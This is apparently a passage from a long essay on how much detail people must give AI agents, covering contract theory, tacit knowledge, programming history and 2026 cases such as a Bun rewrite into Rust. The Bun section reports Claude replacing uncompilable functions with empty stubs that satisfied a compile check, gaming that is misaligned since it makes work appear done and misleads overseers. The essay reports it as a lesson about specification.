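The assumption that the agent wants the opposite of what the principal wants fits AI agents less well. An AI agent usually tries to do what the principal would like and sometimes guesses wrong. If it would guess right nine times out of ten, writing the clause gains only a tenth of v, so good guessing should make specifications shorter. A human agent's reluctance can also make a contract shorter. *Efficiently Imprecise Contracts* (Suzuki, 2020) describes a school that doesn't want to pay a teacher to meet parents. The school can leave meetings out of the contract, because a teacher who finds them costly won't hold them. An AI agent doesn't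 get tired of extra work, so a principal who wants something left undone may have to say so. The school can also write "this is a teaching position" and let a court work out what that includes. A principal who uses a vague word with an AI agent relies on the agent's interpretation, and usually finds out what it was only by checking the work.

*Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) also compares writing a rule once with giving fresh instructions each time. In its model, describing a circumstance for the first time costs e, and restating an action costs a. Let x be the chance that the circumstance changes in any period, and δ the weight each side puts on the next period relative to the present one. When changes in either direction are equally likely, the standing rule is cheaper if e/a is below δx/(1 − δ), the discounted expected number of future changes.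 With δ at 0.95 and x at 0.1, the rule is cheaper if e is less than 1.9 times a. A standing rule therefore makes most sense in a long relationship where circumstances change often.

Sometimes it takes the least work to start with a plain instruction and add a condition the first time it is needed. Battigalli and Maggi think this may explain why supply contracts in the American natural gas industry tended to gain conditional clauses over time. People who keep a file of standing instructions for an agent can do the same, adding a rule after a mistake rather than trying to foresee every case.

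In these models the principal already knows every circumstance that matters, and the only cost is writing it down. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, adds the cost of thinking about what might happen and what each clause would lead to. For an ill-defined goal, this thinking is probably the larger part of S.

### Why complex projects start from incomplete designs

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, study a buyer who must pay for the design before anyone can build, as a client does in private construction. The buyer chooses how complete to make the design and how to pay the builder. A fixed-price contract gives the builder a strong reason to hold down costs, because they keep whatever they save, but every change to the design requires a costly renegotiation. A cost-plus contract, which covers the builder's costs and adds a fee, makes changes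 easy but gives the builder little reason to economise.

A simple project is cheap to design fully, so few changes follow and a fixed price works well. A complex project is expensive to design fully, so the buyer does better to start with an incomplete design, expect changes and pay cost-plus. In a 1999 version, Bajari and Tadelis also favour cost-plus when finishing early is more valuable. Another version, *Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, also considers whether the buyer should hire a builder at all, and concludes that the more complex the product, the stronger the case for making it in-house. For a principal with an agent, that corresponds to doing the task by hand because S is too high.

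Construction contracts offer some evidence on what gaps in a specification cost. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, estimate that the cost of adapting highway paving contracts after the award averages about ten percent of the winning bid. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, examined private building contracts awarded in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. Their analysis suggests that auctions may do badly when projects are complex and designs incomplete, and may keep the buyer from drawing on the contractor's expertise at the design stage. A principal who writes a full specification before involving the agent likewise risks losing the benefit of the agent's expertise.

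The advice to leave complex designs incomplete also applies to AI agents, perhaps more strongly. A principal who changes their mind doesn't have to bargain with an agent over the price of the change. The change takes only r, the time to revise the instruction, and perhaps some wasted computing. An agent also has no profit to protect by cutting corners or padding the bill, so the choice between fixed-price and cost-plus contracts has no close counterpart. It can still cut corners for other reasons.

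But a builder who finds a gap in the drawings has good reason to raise it, since a change may bring extra payment and a wrong guess could lead to a dispute. An agent has no such reason, and if it guesses, the principal has to find the guess while checking. An incomplete specification may therefore save less time than it appears to, because some of the time cut from S is added to C.

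## Knowledge that people cannot put into instructions

A longer specification helps only if the person writing it can put the missing part into words, and often they can't. A skilled person may do something well for years without being able to explain how, and a person with a new goal may not know what they want until they see a result they dislike. Better AI models help a good deal when someone can't explain a skill, but much less when they haven't decided what they want.

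### Polanyi's claim and Autor's paradox

Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), began from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". Skills were his plainest examples. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he writes that he knows how to ride a bicycle but can't tell how he keeps his balance.

Michael Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes a rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. A rider who starts to tip to one side steers towards that side, and the curve brings the bicycle upright again. The curve must be sharper the further the bicycle leans, and gentler the faster it goes. The rule is 1/R = g tan θ / v², where R is the radius of the curve, g the acceleration due to gravity, θ the angle of lean and v the speed. For the same lean, doubling the speed means the curve need only be a quarter as sharp. Riders do not calculate this, and memorising the formula does not keep a beginner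 from falling off.

Polanyi explains this through attention. A cyclist attends to the road, which he calls focal awareness, and relies on small sensations of tilt and pressure without attending to them, which he calls subsidiary awareness. People can describe what they attend to, but they are unsure or ignorant of the things they merely rely on, and those things lose their meaning when given full attention. A pianist who starts watching their own fingers is liable to stumble. So telling an expert to concentrate harder on each step is a poor way to get a description of their skill.

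In 2014 the economist David Autor named this observation Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which work computers had taken over. A conventional program needs somebody to write out every step, so computers did well at bookkeeping and repetitive production, where people could state the steps. They did badly at work that depends on common sense, judgement or adaptability, such as tidying a hotel room or persuading a client. Autor saw two ways around this problem. Engineers could simplify the surroundings until a machine could work there without judgement, as they do in factories, or machines could infer the rules from examples.

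### Why things go unsaid

The receptionist at the clinic that wants fewer missed appointments knows several things that a specification for the reminder task would probably omit. She would never put the reason for a visit in a text message, because a husband or child might read it, but it wouldn't occur to her to tell anyone this. She knows which patients come by a bus that has stopped running on Fridays, and could list them if she had a free afternoon. She can also hear when a caller who says "see you Tuesday" doesn't intend to come, but she doesn't know how she can tell.

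The sociologist Collins has studied for decades how scientists pass on what they know. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* sorts tacit knowledge by what prevents people from stating it. The text-message rule and the list of bus passengers are both what he calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could describe if somebody made the effort. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to the book's reviewers, he gives ordinary reasons why nobody has. People keep secrets, or the person who knows doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear, which he calls "mismatched saliences".

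Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks people could in principle make this explicit too, as the formula for the curve suggests. He is much more doubtful about collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a group and includes its sense of what is acceptable. He argues that machines can do much of a master baker's work but can't judge how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable. Similarly, a specification that asks only for a win would allow a martial artist to smash the opponent's head with a baseball bat, which everybody in the sport knows isn't a legitimate move.

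Collins does not expect small steps from present knowledge to make collective knowledge explicit, though he allows that some genius may manage it. He also insists that the kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together. The receptionist's ability to recognize a reluctant caller, for example, probably combines a trained ear with a local sense of how people avoid saying no.

People who lack a piece of tacit knowledge can't tell which kind it is. Collins's first study, published in 1974, followed scientists learning to build a new kind of laser. Much of the knowledge they lacked was relational, so somebody could have written it down, but they still had to spend time with people who had it. An agent can't learn that way. When an expert tells a principal that something "can't be explained", it is worth checking whether anybody has tried.

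### What experts leave out

Some of the clearest measurements of this unstated knowledge come from surgery, because trainees learn operations largely by assisting and watching senior colleagues. With years of practice, the steps of an operation run together and surgeons perform them with little conscious attention. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe a complex procedure. Surgeons who described it from unaided recall left out almost 70% of the information a novice would need. Cognitive task analysis, a set of interview methods that lead an expert through the judgements behind each step, captured more of the actions and decisions.

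A similar comparison used experts teaching a clinical procedure. Researchers transcribed the lessons and checked them against a list of 46 steps.

| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The experts explained how to perform an action, rather than what to do, only 13% of the time. In later interviews, they described an average of 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and 31 with prompting from a trained interviewer, which still left out about a third of the procedure.

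These figures probably overstate what a trainee misses, since a surgeon demonstrating a cut shows things they never mention. They overstate less for an agent that receives only text. The high share of missing decisions is worrying for delegation, because an agent has to guess at any choice the instructions leave out, but the percentage is rough because the list has only five decisions. The surgeons also weren't writing a specification, which would have given them time to reread and correct it.

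Builders of expert systems met the same obstacle in the 1970s and 1980s. An expert system was a program that reproduced a specialist's judgements with a long list of if-then rules, for instance to identify the bacteria behind an infection. Programmers got the rules by interviewing specialists, which was so slow that Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, called knowledge acquisition its bottleneck. The work went better when specialists could see the program get a particular case wrong. A doctor who couldn't list a rule's exceptions in advance could often name one after seeing the program's mistake.

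### Finding out what one wants by seeing it

The doctor in that example already knew the exception and needed a reminder. In other cases, a principal may have no view on a question until they see a result that raises it.

In 1982 Swartout and Balzer rejected the claim that programmers should complete a specification before implementation starts. *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* gives two reasons. One is that the available technology can force changes to the specification. A programmer who stores a stack (a pile of data from which the newest item is always taken first) in a fixed-size array may impose a depth limit that nobody asked for. The other is that implementation can reveal opportunities to improve the specification. A programmer adding a search command to a text editor might reuse an existing pattern-matching routine, find that it handles wild cards,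 and decide that the command should too.

The clinic would have a similar experience. Its booking system might release new appointments only overnight, so anyone who books for the next day gets no reminder. Or the messaging service might let patients cancel by reply, and the clinic might then want to offer the empty slot to someone on a waiting list, which the original request didn't include. When the work is delegated, the agent runs into the overnight delay, and unless it asks the principal about it, the principal may first hear of it from a patient.

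Berry and Wing (1984) noticed that people had produced good software both by specifying first and by building a prototype first. They suggest that in both cases the implementation was the second time somebody had thought carefully through the problem, and that this perhaps mattered more than the choice of method. If they are right, a principal who writes a specification and hands it over misses the chance to think the problem through again. Checking the result makes up for some of this, but checking an answer is different from working one out, and a tired checker can skip the careful thought.

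The most direct evidence that people's standards change as they see results comes from people who evaluate language models. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers score a model's outputs automatically. GPT-4 suggests criteria, such as length or tone, which the developer can edit. A model then writes several candidate tests for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a grader model. While waiting, the developer marks outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the tests that best match those marks, failing the bad outputs but few of the good ones.

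Shankar and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for evaluating language model outputs. People needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading, a problem the paper calls criteria drift. Participants who graded some outputs before writing any criteria still refined the criteria later, and even changed grades they had already given. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs that people had seen. That isn't surprising, since few people would think to write "don't apologise" before seeing several outputs that contain apologies.

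Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. Their study had nine participants, too few to support so strong a claim. The participants also worked on a task the researchers supplied, because their own data might have been confidential, and people probably have firmer standards for work they do every week. But someone giving an agent a new goal is more like these participants than like someone repeating familiar work. The finding also fits what Swartout and Balzer argued about software forty years earlier.

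Drift also weakens the case for reusing a specification. Spread over ten runs, 3.5 hours of writing comes to only 21 minutes per run if the specification stays right. But if the principal's standards change at the sixth run, the principal has to revise the text and perhaps recheck the first five results. People also sometimes learn the wrong lessons from results. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people new to writing prompts concluded too much from single failures and threw away prompts that may have been good.

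### Learning from examples instead of rules

The main reply to Polanyi's paradox is that nobody has to tell a machine what it can learn from examples. Few English speakers could say why "a big red balloon" sounds right and "a red big balloon" doesn't, yet language models get the order right because they have learned from an enormous amount of text. Nobody had managed to turn strong Go players' sense of a good position into rules, but DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by learning from records of games between strong human players.

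Models that learn from examples need shorter specifications. When Autor wrote, nobody could tell a program to summarise some changes briefly in the house style and expect a usable summary. Developers now put such sentences in files of standing instructions, and the agent decides how brief to be. The omissions in the surgical studies also matter less than they would have for an expert system, because medical books and articles cover many of the steps that a surgeon forgets to mention, and a model trained on them may fill those steps in.

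Suppose a procedure works only if the agent gets every unstated step right, and the agent guesses each one correctly with probability g, independently of the others. An expert's unprompted description leaves out 26 of the 46 steps, and a prompted one leaves out 15. The agent's chance of getting every step right is then g²⁶ with the unprompted description and g¹⁵ with the prompted one.

| Chance of guessing each missing step | Unprompted description | Prompted description |
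|---|---|---|
| 95% | 26% | 46% |
| 99% | 77% | 86% |

Raising the agent's reliability on each step from 95% to 99% helps the unprompted description far more than the interview does. A principal with a good enough agent can therefore skip spelling out much of general practice. But real steps are not independent or equally important, and an agent that is 99% reliable on textbook steps may be much less reliable on steps specific to one hospital.

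Collins's collective knowledge is a harder test, but models have done better on it than his account suggests they would. They can usually tell whether a joke suits a wedding. Collins counts building a machine as a way of making knowledge explicit, because he thinks nobody would build one they couldn't use or interpret. By that standard, a model that reliably judged what a group finds acceptable would come close to making collective knowledge explicit, which he thought no foreseeable method could do. But models learn norms from people's writing, so they mostly learn the norms of whoever wrote the most. Hardly anybody has written down the norms of, for example, a clinic whose patients are mostly elderly farmers.

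Ethan Mollick wrote in a 2025 column that organisations are "a bit of a mess" and run on unwritten rules and undocumented processes. This makes them hard to automate by traditional methods, which need clear rules. He suggested that firms might soon be able to ignore how they produce something. For example, they could define what a good sales report looks like, train an AI to produce one, and let it work out the steps.

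Defining a good report is easier than describing how a department makes one, but participants in the EvalGen study couldn't do it in advance. Some developers propose that the firm express its standard as a benchmark of inputs with ideal outputs, and require whoever builds the agent to reach an agreed score. Twenty new examples of an eight-hour task take 160 hours to produce. If the agent then succeeds 90% of the time and each result takes an hour to check, a run saves 6.2 hours on average, so the total time saved exceeds the time spent on the examples by the 26th run. Using reports that the firm has already written takes much less time, but somebody has to pick out the good ones.

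Old records show what people did but seldom why, so an agent can copy a decision without knowing when it stops applying. They omit decisions made by phone and options that nobody tried. They also preserve habits that the principal may be trying to end. An agent that learned from the clinic's booking history would learn to schedule as the clinic always has, even though too many patients miss appointments under that schedule.

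Agents also still struggle with some judgements that experienced people make without a written rule. A lack of tacit knowledge may partly explain why METR's staff did not find the evaluations that models designed useful, although the models had read many published ones.

### What better models leave behind

Better models should remove most of the work of stating what everybody in a trade knows, whether or not they can put it into words. They can also remove some of the work of stating what only people in one firm know, if the firm keeps good records and gives the agent access to them. The list of patients who come by bus is still in the receptionist's head, so somebody has to ask her for it, but an agent could do that and write up her answers.

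A principal who hasn't made up their mind costs time even with an agent that never errs. Let m be the number of results the principal has to see before their standards settle. Using the earlier symbols, the principal spends

S + mC + (m − 1)r

hours. With an hour to specify, an hour to check and half an hour to revise, three rounds take five hours and five rounds take eight, which is as long as the example task takes by hand. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, since somebody doing the job themselves would also change their mind along the way and probably need more than eight hours. But raising the agent's success rate does nothing to reduce m.

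Agents can make each round faster. A principal can look at a sample page before the agent writes the whole document, or compare two versions side by side. When execution was slow, few principals had time for five attempts, and many accepted the second. Faster attempts may therefore lead people to spend more time working out what they want, and to get a better result.

Some questions stay open however many versions the principal sees, because nobody has made the decision yet. An agent with all of a clinic's records could work out how long patients had waited and how often the doctor had been idle, and could even predict which of the two the manager would rather reduce. But if the manager and the doctor disagree about which to reduce, someone at the clinic has to decide, because the records can't settle it.

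## How much detail a specification needs: from COBOL to AI coding agents

A principal who knows what they want and can put it into words still has to judge how much detail to include. Programmers have faced this question longest, because early computers needed every step spelled out. Since the 1940s, people have repeatedly promised that the next tool would let anyone describe a result and leave the steps to the machine. Each tool reduced the amount of writing, but somebody still had to decide what the program should do.

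### Four versions of one promise

In May 1959 computer users, manufacturers and government officials met at the Pentagon to plan COBOL, a business programming language made of English words. They meant novices to write it and managers to read it, and a line such as MULTIPLY HOURLY-RATE BY HOURS-WORKED GIVING GROSS-PAY is readable. COBOL was more successful at letting programs move between machines. According to the website History of Information, essentially the same program ran on two makes of computer in December 1960. But somebody still had to notice that the GROSS-PAY line leaves out overtime, and write the lines that add it. This work usually fell to professional programmers, who soon replaced the English names with abbreviations.

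Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, traces the phrase "automatic programming" to a paper that Saul Gorn wrote in the 1940s, when programmers punched holes in paper tape by hand. With Gorn's system, they would write a short code such as CLA and the machine would punch the holes. People later used the same phrase for languages such as FORTRAN and ALGOL. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, reports that most observers credited high-level languages with making programmers at least five times as productive. FORTRAN also let many scientists write their own programs instead of hiring someone, though they still had to work out the method of calculation.

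In the early 1980s the promise moved to "fourth-generation" languages, in which a person asks for a report and the software works out how to get it from the database. Willison, in *Application development without programmers*, quotes the preface of James Martin's 1982 book of that name, which predicted that such languages would "change the entire fabric" of data processing. Green (1984), in *Productivity in the Forth Generation*, reported severalfold gains in productivity, but from six cases chosen as success stories. *Fourth Generation Languages and End Users* looked at seven organisations and found that managers hadn't considered end users when choosing the languages and that very few end users touched them. The languages had instead given professional staff a faster tool. Office workers did begin to do their own computing in those years with the spreadsheet, which Brooks noted had replaced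 large numbers of custom programs, but they still had to enter the formulas.

Since 2023, companies have made the same promise about language models, which accept ordinary prose. CodeSpeak's *Spec-Driven Code Evolution*, the documentation for a product still in early testing, tells users to write plain English descriptions and maintain those instead of the code. CodeSpeak claims the descriptions are typically 5 to 10 times shorter than the code they produce. Agents can do far more with a loose description than any earlier tool could, but most of the agent users Ververs and colleagues surveyed would still have a human decide what a task must achieve.

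### Why the programmers stayed

Parnas wrote his essay when he resigned from a panel that advised on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. He called automatic programming "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers then had. If a specification describes a method, he argued, then writing it is programming. If it describes only the result, the computer has to find a method, and programs produced this way were usually "woefully inefficient". People also make mistakes when they describe results, as they do with methods.

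Language models have removed much of the second difficulty, since an agent asked to sort a list will choose a fast method unprompted. They don't help with his other objection, that nobody knew enough about enemy missiles and decoys to write a specification worth trusting.

Brooks divided the difficulty of software into essence, which is working out interlocking concepts, and accident, which is expressing them in a form a machine can run. The great gains of the past had come from removing accidents. He argued that unless accidents took more than nine-tenths of the effort, removing all of them could not make the work ten times faster. This is the same 1/d ceiling that limits an agent's speed-up. He thought the hardest single part was deciding precisely what to build, and that clients couldn't settle this before trying some versions. He therefore recommended building prototypes quickly, which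 agents now make easy.

Brooks allowed one exception to Parnas's argument. Some programs generated good sorting routines, or solved certain differential equations, from a bare statement of the problem. They worked because a few parameters described each problem, many methods were known, and people had worked out rules for choosing among them. Brooks could hardly imagine how this would spread to ordinary software. A language model has learned a vast number of methods and is fairly good at choosing among them, so it meets the last two conditions far more widely than he expected. Whether a few parameters describe the problem still depends on what the principal wants.

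Dijkstra (1979), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, objected to programming in English. He argued that giving the machine more of the work does not necessarily leave less for the person, because a poor interface adds work on both sides. Formal symbols follow a few simple rules that exclude many kinds of nonsense, whereas a statement in ordinary prose can be nonsense without looking like it. He thought mathematics had advanced only once it replaced words with symbols, and he suspected that machines programmed in English would be as difficult to make as to use.

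They were difficult to make, but they are easy to start using, which he did not expect. They still rely on formal symbols, because an agent turns the English into code that compilers and tests can check. But a principal who reads only the English loses much of the protection he attributed to formal symbols. If two sentences of a request contradict each other, the agent may pick one, and the resulting code will still run.

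### Writing as a way of thinking

Leslie Lamport created TLA+, a mathematical language for describing computer systems. In *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?* he argues that specifications are useful even if no code is generated from them, because people find out whether they understand something by trying to explain it in writing. Architects likewise find blueprints useful even though no machine builds from them.

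Lamport estimates that a couple of prose sentences would be enough to specify 95% of the code programmers write. He wants more detail for the rest. He once needed a small change to a standard algorithm that seemed simple, but it took him a full day in TLA+ to get it right, and he isn't sure that ordinary testing would have found all the errors.

Another of his examples is closer to what a principal faces. He wanted a program that lays out formulas on a page to align them the way the user intended, which nobody can state exactly. He wrote six alignment rules in careful prose, and the code for them came to 850 lines. The rules were easy to code but hard to get right, and he found six rules much easier to correct than 850 lines. The finished program still gets some formulas wrong, because the right answer is partly a matter of taste.

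Lamport does not promise that specifications save time, and he expects programmers who think them a waste of time to write useless ones. If the value of a specification is in the thinking, then someone who asks an agent to turn one sentence into ten pages saves the typing but may skip the thinking, and the ten pages will still look carefully thought out.

Lamport's case for specifying first is weaker against programmers who argue that clients who don't know what they want should just be shown some code. He answers that no architect would work that way, but architects draw first because a house costs far more than a drawing. When an agent can produce a working version in an hour, that version may teach the client more than a specification would. Lamport's reply is stronger for faults that a trial seldom reveals, such as two parts of a system that interfere with each other only occasionally.

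### The dispute in 2026

*A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post by the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez on the blog Haskell for all, applies Dijkstra's objection to coding agents. Her main example is Symphony, OpenAI software that assigns work to such agents. OpenAI published a specification and invited people to have an agent build Symphony from it in any programming language. Gonzalez found that the document contains formulas, lists of database fields and passages that are plainly code. One rule sets the delay before the nth retry after a failure at 10,000 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ milliseconds, up to a limit of five minutes, and writing it in English instead of code would save almost no work.

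She concludes that prose precise enough to reliably produce a working program has to become code, or something very like it. By her own measure, the Symphony specification is a sixth of the size of OpenAI's implementation, a ratio within the range CodeSpeak advertises. She and CodeSpeak roughly agree on how much shorter a specification can be, but disagree about whether the short version is enough.

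Gonzalez asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and after Claude fixed them the program ran without errors but made no progress on a test request to create an empty repository. This was one attempt in a fairly uncommon language, and a later model might succeed. On the choice of Haskell, Gonzalez replies that an agent that needs a popular language isn't generalising beyond its training data. She also points to YAML, a format for data files. It has an extremely detailed specification and a set of official tests, yet the vast majority of programs that read it don't fully conform.

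In January, Drew Breunig had reported the opposite result in *All You Need is Specs?* (Breunig, 2026). He released a software library, whenwords, that contains no code, only about 500 lines of specification, 125 tests and a short prompt for an agent. Its five functions convert between computer timestamps and phrases such as "3 hours ago". Claude built it correctly at the first attempt in all seven programming languages he tried, and he also got it working as Excel formulas.

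The specification runs to about a hundred lines per function, so it saves little writing for anyone who needs only one language, and most of the benefit comes from reuse. Breunig thinks the approach suits small utilities and little else. If he rewords a sentence to fix the Elixir version, he may break the Ruby one. Checking four agents in twenty languages against whenwords's 125 tests would mean 80 builds and 10,000 test results after every change, and the database SQLite has 51,445 tests. Each user would also have a different program, so a maintainer could rarely reproduce a reported bug. The tests probably explain much of the contrast with Symphony. The whenwords agent could compare its output with known answers and keep going until they matched. Symphony manages other agents and depends on an outside service, so it is much harder to check in that way.

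Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, thinks critics such as Dijkstra have misunderstood how people find out what they need. His *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall* (2026) distinguishes specification-driven development from the old "waterfall" method, in which a team settled the whole design before anyone wrote code. He expects specifications to be incomplete and to contradict themselves. A team gives an agent a partial specification, looks at the result, revises the specification and runs the agent again. He thinks exact mathematical statements are useful, but only rarely. People still have to settle conflicts between requirements, which he considers perhaps their most crucial role. He reports that teams gain most when their agents can run alone for long periods, though he gives no figures, and his employer sells a tool built on the method.

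Gonzalez wants any competent agent to be able to produce a working program from the document alone. Brooker needs only a document good enough to get the next version right, given the existing code and a team that will correct it. Most principals can accept his lower standard, but under it the text gradually stops being a full account of the program. For instance, CodeSpeak has a command for fixing code that is faulty even though the specification is correct, so a fresh build from the specification could bring the fault back.

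### What can go without saying

Gonzalez's argument is strongest when only one program will do, but usually many will. Someone who doesn't care about Symphony's exact delays can write "wait longer after each failure", and nearly any agent will choose sensible ones. As CodeSpeak points out, much code consists of details that go without saying between people, and programmers spelled them out only because machines couldn't infer them. Language models often can, so the writer has to specify only what they want done differently from usual.

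In *The Specification Spectrum*, Livshits suggests testing a sorting function by giving it thousands of random lists and checking that no item in the result is larger than the one after it. Taken literally, this is a poor specification, because a function that always returned an empty list would pass. But people who ask an agent to sort a list don't get an empty one back. Everybody takes it for granted that sorting keeps the items, so the writer can safely leave out that half of the definition.

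Now suppose the clinic asks for a list of its patients sorted by name, including Anna van den Berg. The Dutch file her under B and Belgians under V. If the clinic's paper records follow the Dutch rule and the agent follows the Belgian one, the receptionist will look under B, find nothing and perhaps register her a second time. One sentence in the request would prevent this, but a person who has filed by the Dutch rule for twenty years is unlikely to think of it as a choice.

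The argument therefore holds only if the writer knows where their wishes are unusual. Suppose a program involves 300 choices and the clinic's wishes differ from the agent's defaults on 12 of them. The clinic can then write 12 sentences instead of 300. If it thinks of only nine, three choices will be wrong, and nobody can tell from the request which three. Somebody has to check all 300 to be sure of finding them, or wait until they cause trouble. Defaults cut the writing by a factor of 25 here, but they cut the thinking by much less. Relying on them makes sense when a wrong guess does little harm and is easy to see, like the colour of a button, but not when it stays hidden until a patient is harmed. Researchers have begun deleting details from specifications to measure how often agents guess wrong.

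Some choices have no common default, so two builds from the same specification will differ. The difference hardly matters for the wording of a reminder, but when one program writes dates that another has to read, the specification has to be exact. The more choices it has to state exactly, the closer it gets to the code-like document that Gonzalez described.

How unusual a request is also depends on how much money or effort it takes to insist on it. Brooks observed that in the 1950s and 1960s firms rejected ready-made payroll software because their requirements were too particular, but by the 1980s they were buying it. Their needs were no simpler, but while the owner of a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a custom program, the owner of a $50,000 machine could not and changed the payroll procedure to fit the software. Agents may push the other way by making custom programs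 cheap. But people who have to work out and write down each way their needs differ from the default will still be tempted to accept the default, even when what they first wanted was good.

### When the specification already exists

A working program with thorough tests is about the most detailed specification anyone could have. Brooks wrote that clients who ask for a new system that works like the old one never want exactly that, but the client in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) wanted almost exactly that.

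Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript code. It was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so were causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. The team had written Bun's tests in a third language, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. A full run on Linux makes about 1.4 million checks, or 2.6 for every line of Zig.

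Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He tried the process on 3 files before running it on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and for each copy that wrote code, at least two others checked that code for faults. When something went wrong, he corrected the instructions rather than the code. After 11 days, every test passed on every platform and he merged the new version. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

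Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At 230 working days a year, that is 690 days of work, compared with the 11 days he took, a speed-up of roughly sixty. By the 1/d formula, the part he still did himself was at most about 1.6% of the job. Nobody did the job by hand for comparison, and the 11 days leave out the security reviews and fixes that followed. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its Claude Fable 5 model. The new version does work outside his team. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the copy of Claude Code on his own computer.

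Even this specification had gaps. Sumner's instruction "let's get all the crates to compile" (a crate is a unit of Rust code) led Claude to replace functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. An agent asked to sort a list wouldn't leave the function empty, but here Claude was working towards a check that empty functions could pass. Sumner added a rule telling the reviewing copies of Claude to reject suspicious workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

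The tests also missed faults, and Sumner lists 19 known ones that the rewrite introduced. In one, the Rust version kept a placeholder of 64 where the original used 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed. Tests can also require behavior that was accidental. One required Bun to report an error on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, because the old version ran out of room. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the file, so it failed the test. Someone then had to decide whether Bun was ever supposed to report that error.

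The port is good evidence of how fast agents can work when people have already settled what the result should do. It is much weaker evidence about new work, because Sumner began writing Bun in April 2021 and the specification he gave Claude had built up over five years of design, use and bug reports. A new product has no old version to compare with, and nobody can write its tests before deciding how it should behave. Lamport adds that a list of tests is usually a poor specification because it is hard to work out from the list what should happen in other cases. Sumner also made the port's largest decisions, which the old code did not settle. He chose to use Rust, convert everything at once and keep the old structure, and for the second choice he drew on a port he had done by hand years before.

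A team doing new work can still borrow part of its specification. Breunig notes that well-defined standards, like those a web browser has to follow, help agents build complex software relatively quickly. A team making a new browser could give its agents the published standards and write down only how its browser should differ. The less the team has to write, the more the project resembles Sumner's. For a product that nobody has built before, for users whose needs nobody has studied, the team has to write almost the whole specification itself.

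## How long specifications take to write and what skill they need

There are few direct measurements of how long people take to write a specification. A typical example is Sumner's three hours of discussion with Claude before the Bun port, which is one programmer's account of one unusual job. Researchers have more often measured related quantities, such as how much people write in a fixed time, how developers split their day when they work with an agent, and how long experts take to do tasks that someone else has already specified. Some of these measurements put rough limits on how long it takes to write a specification.

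### Briefs for a colleague and for an AI

Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals at their own institution, Google DeepMind, to imagine that a new member was joining their team. Each participant chose a project that would take a few months, such as building a note-taking tool or planning a home renovation, and wrote one brief for a human colleague and one for an AI, with 20 minutes for each. The researchers varied which brief came first and told participants that the AI ran on the latest models (then Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5) and could run code, search the internet and write documents.

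The briefs averaged 346 words for the AI (standard deviation 220) and 175 for the colleague (standard deviation 132). All 16 participants told the AI exactly what to produce, half listed the sources it should use, and roughly half said when it had to stop and check in. The man planning the renovation sent the AI to the city's building department, its planning department and social media posts by people with first-hand experience. He would have cut nearly all of this for a person, because he wouldn't have hired anybody who didn't know to ask the planning department.

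The researchers fixed the time, so the study doesn't show how long people would take without a limit. Participants said their briefs felt complete, but the researchers acknowledge that the time limit reduced their length. Length is also a poor measure of effort. Participants condensed their rambling thoughts for a colleague, whose attention they considered valuable, but felt free to give the AI everything unsorted, so the shorter brief for the colleague may have taken just as much work.

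Nobody ran the briefs either, so it is unknown whether the extra 171 words improved anything. Participants added them because they believed that an AI follows instructions literally and proceeds when it should ask. One feared that an AI told to use a database would pick an elaborate one that needs constant upkeep, while a colleague would pick something simple. People form such beliefs by using particular models, and a current agent might choose the simple database unprompted. The participants were also heavy AI users at a company where they seldom see what the computing costs.

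The AI briefs were extremely thin by METR's standards. The payments task that Marcus describes had a 3,000-word brief for just under 24 hours of work, or about 127 words per hour. Three months is roughly 500 working hours, so the AI briefs contained less than one word per hour. At these participants' pace of 17 words a minute, writing 3,000 words would take almost three hours, about an eighth of the time the experts needed for the job. This is only an illustration, since the pace comes from a deadline. Nobody would specify three months of work in that much detail before starting. People would settle most of the detail along the way, and that time would also count towards the specification cost.

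### How developers divide their time

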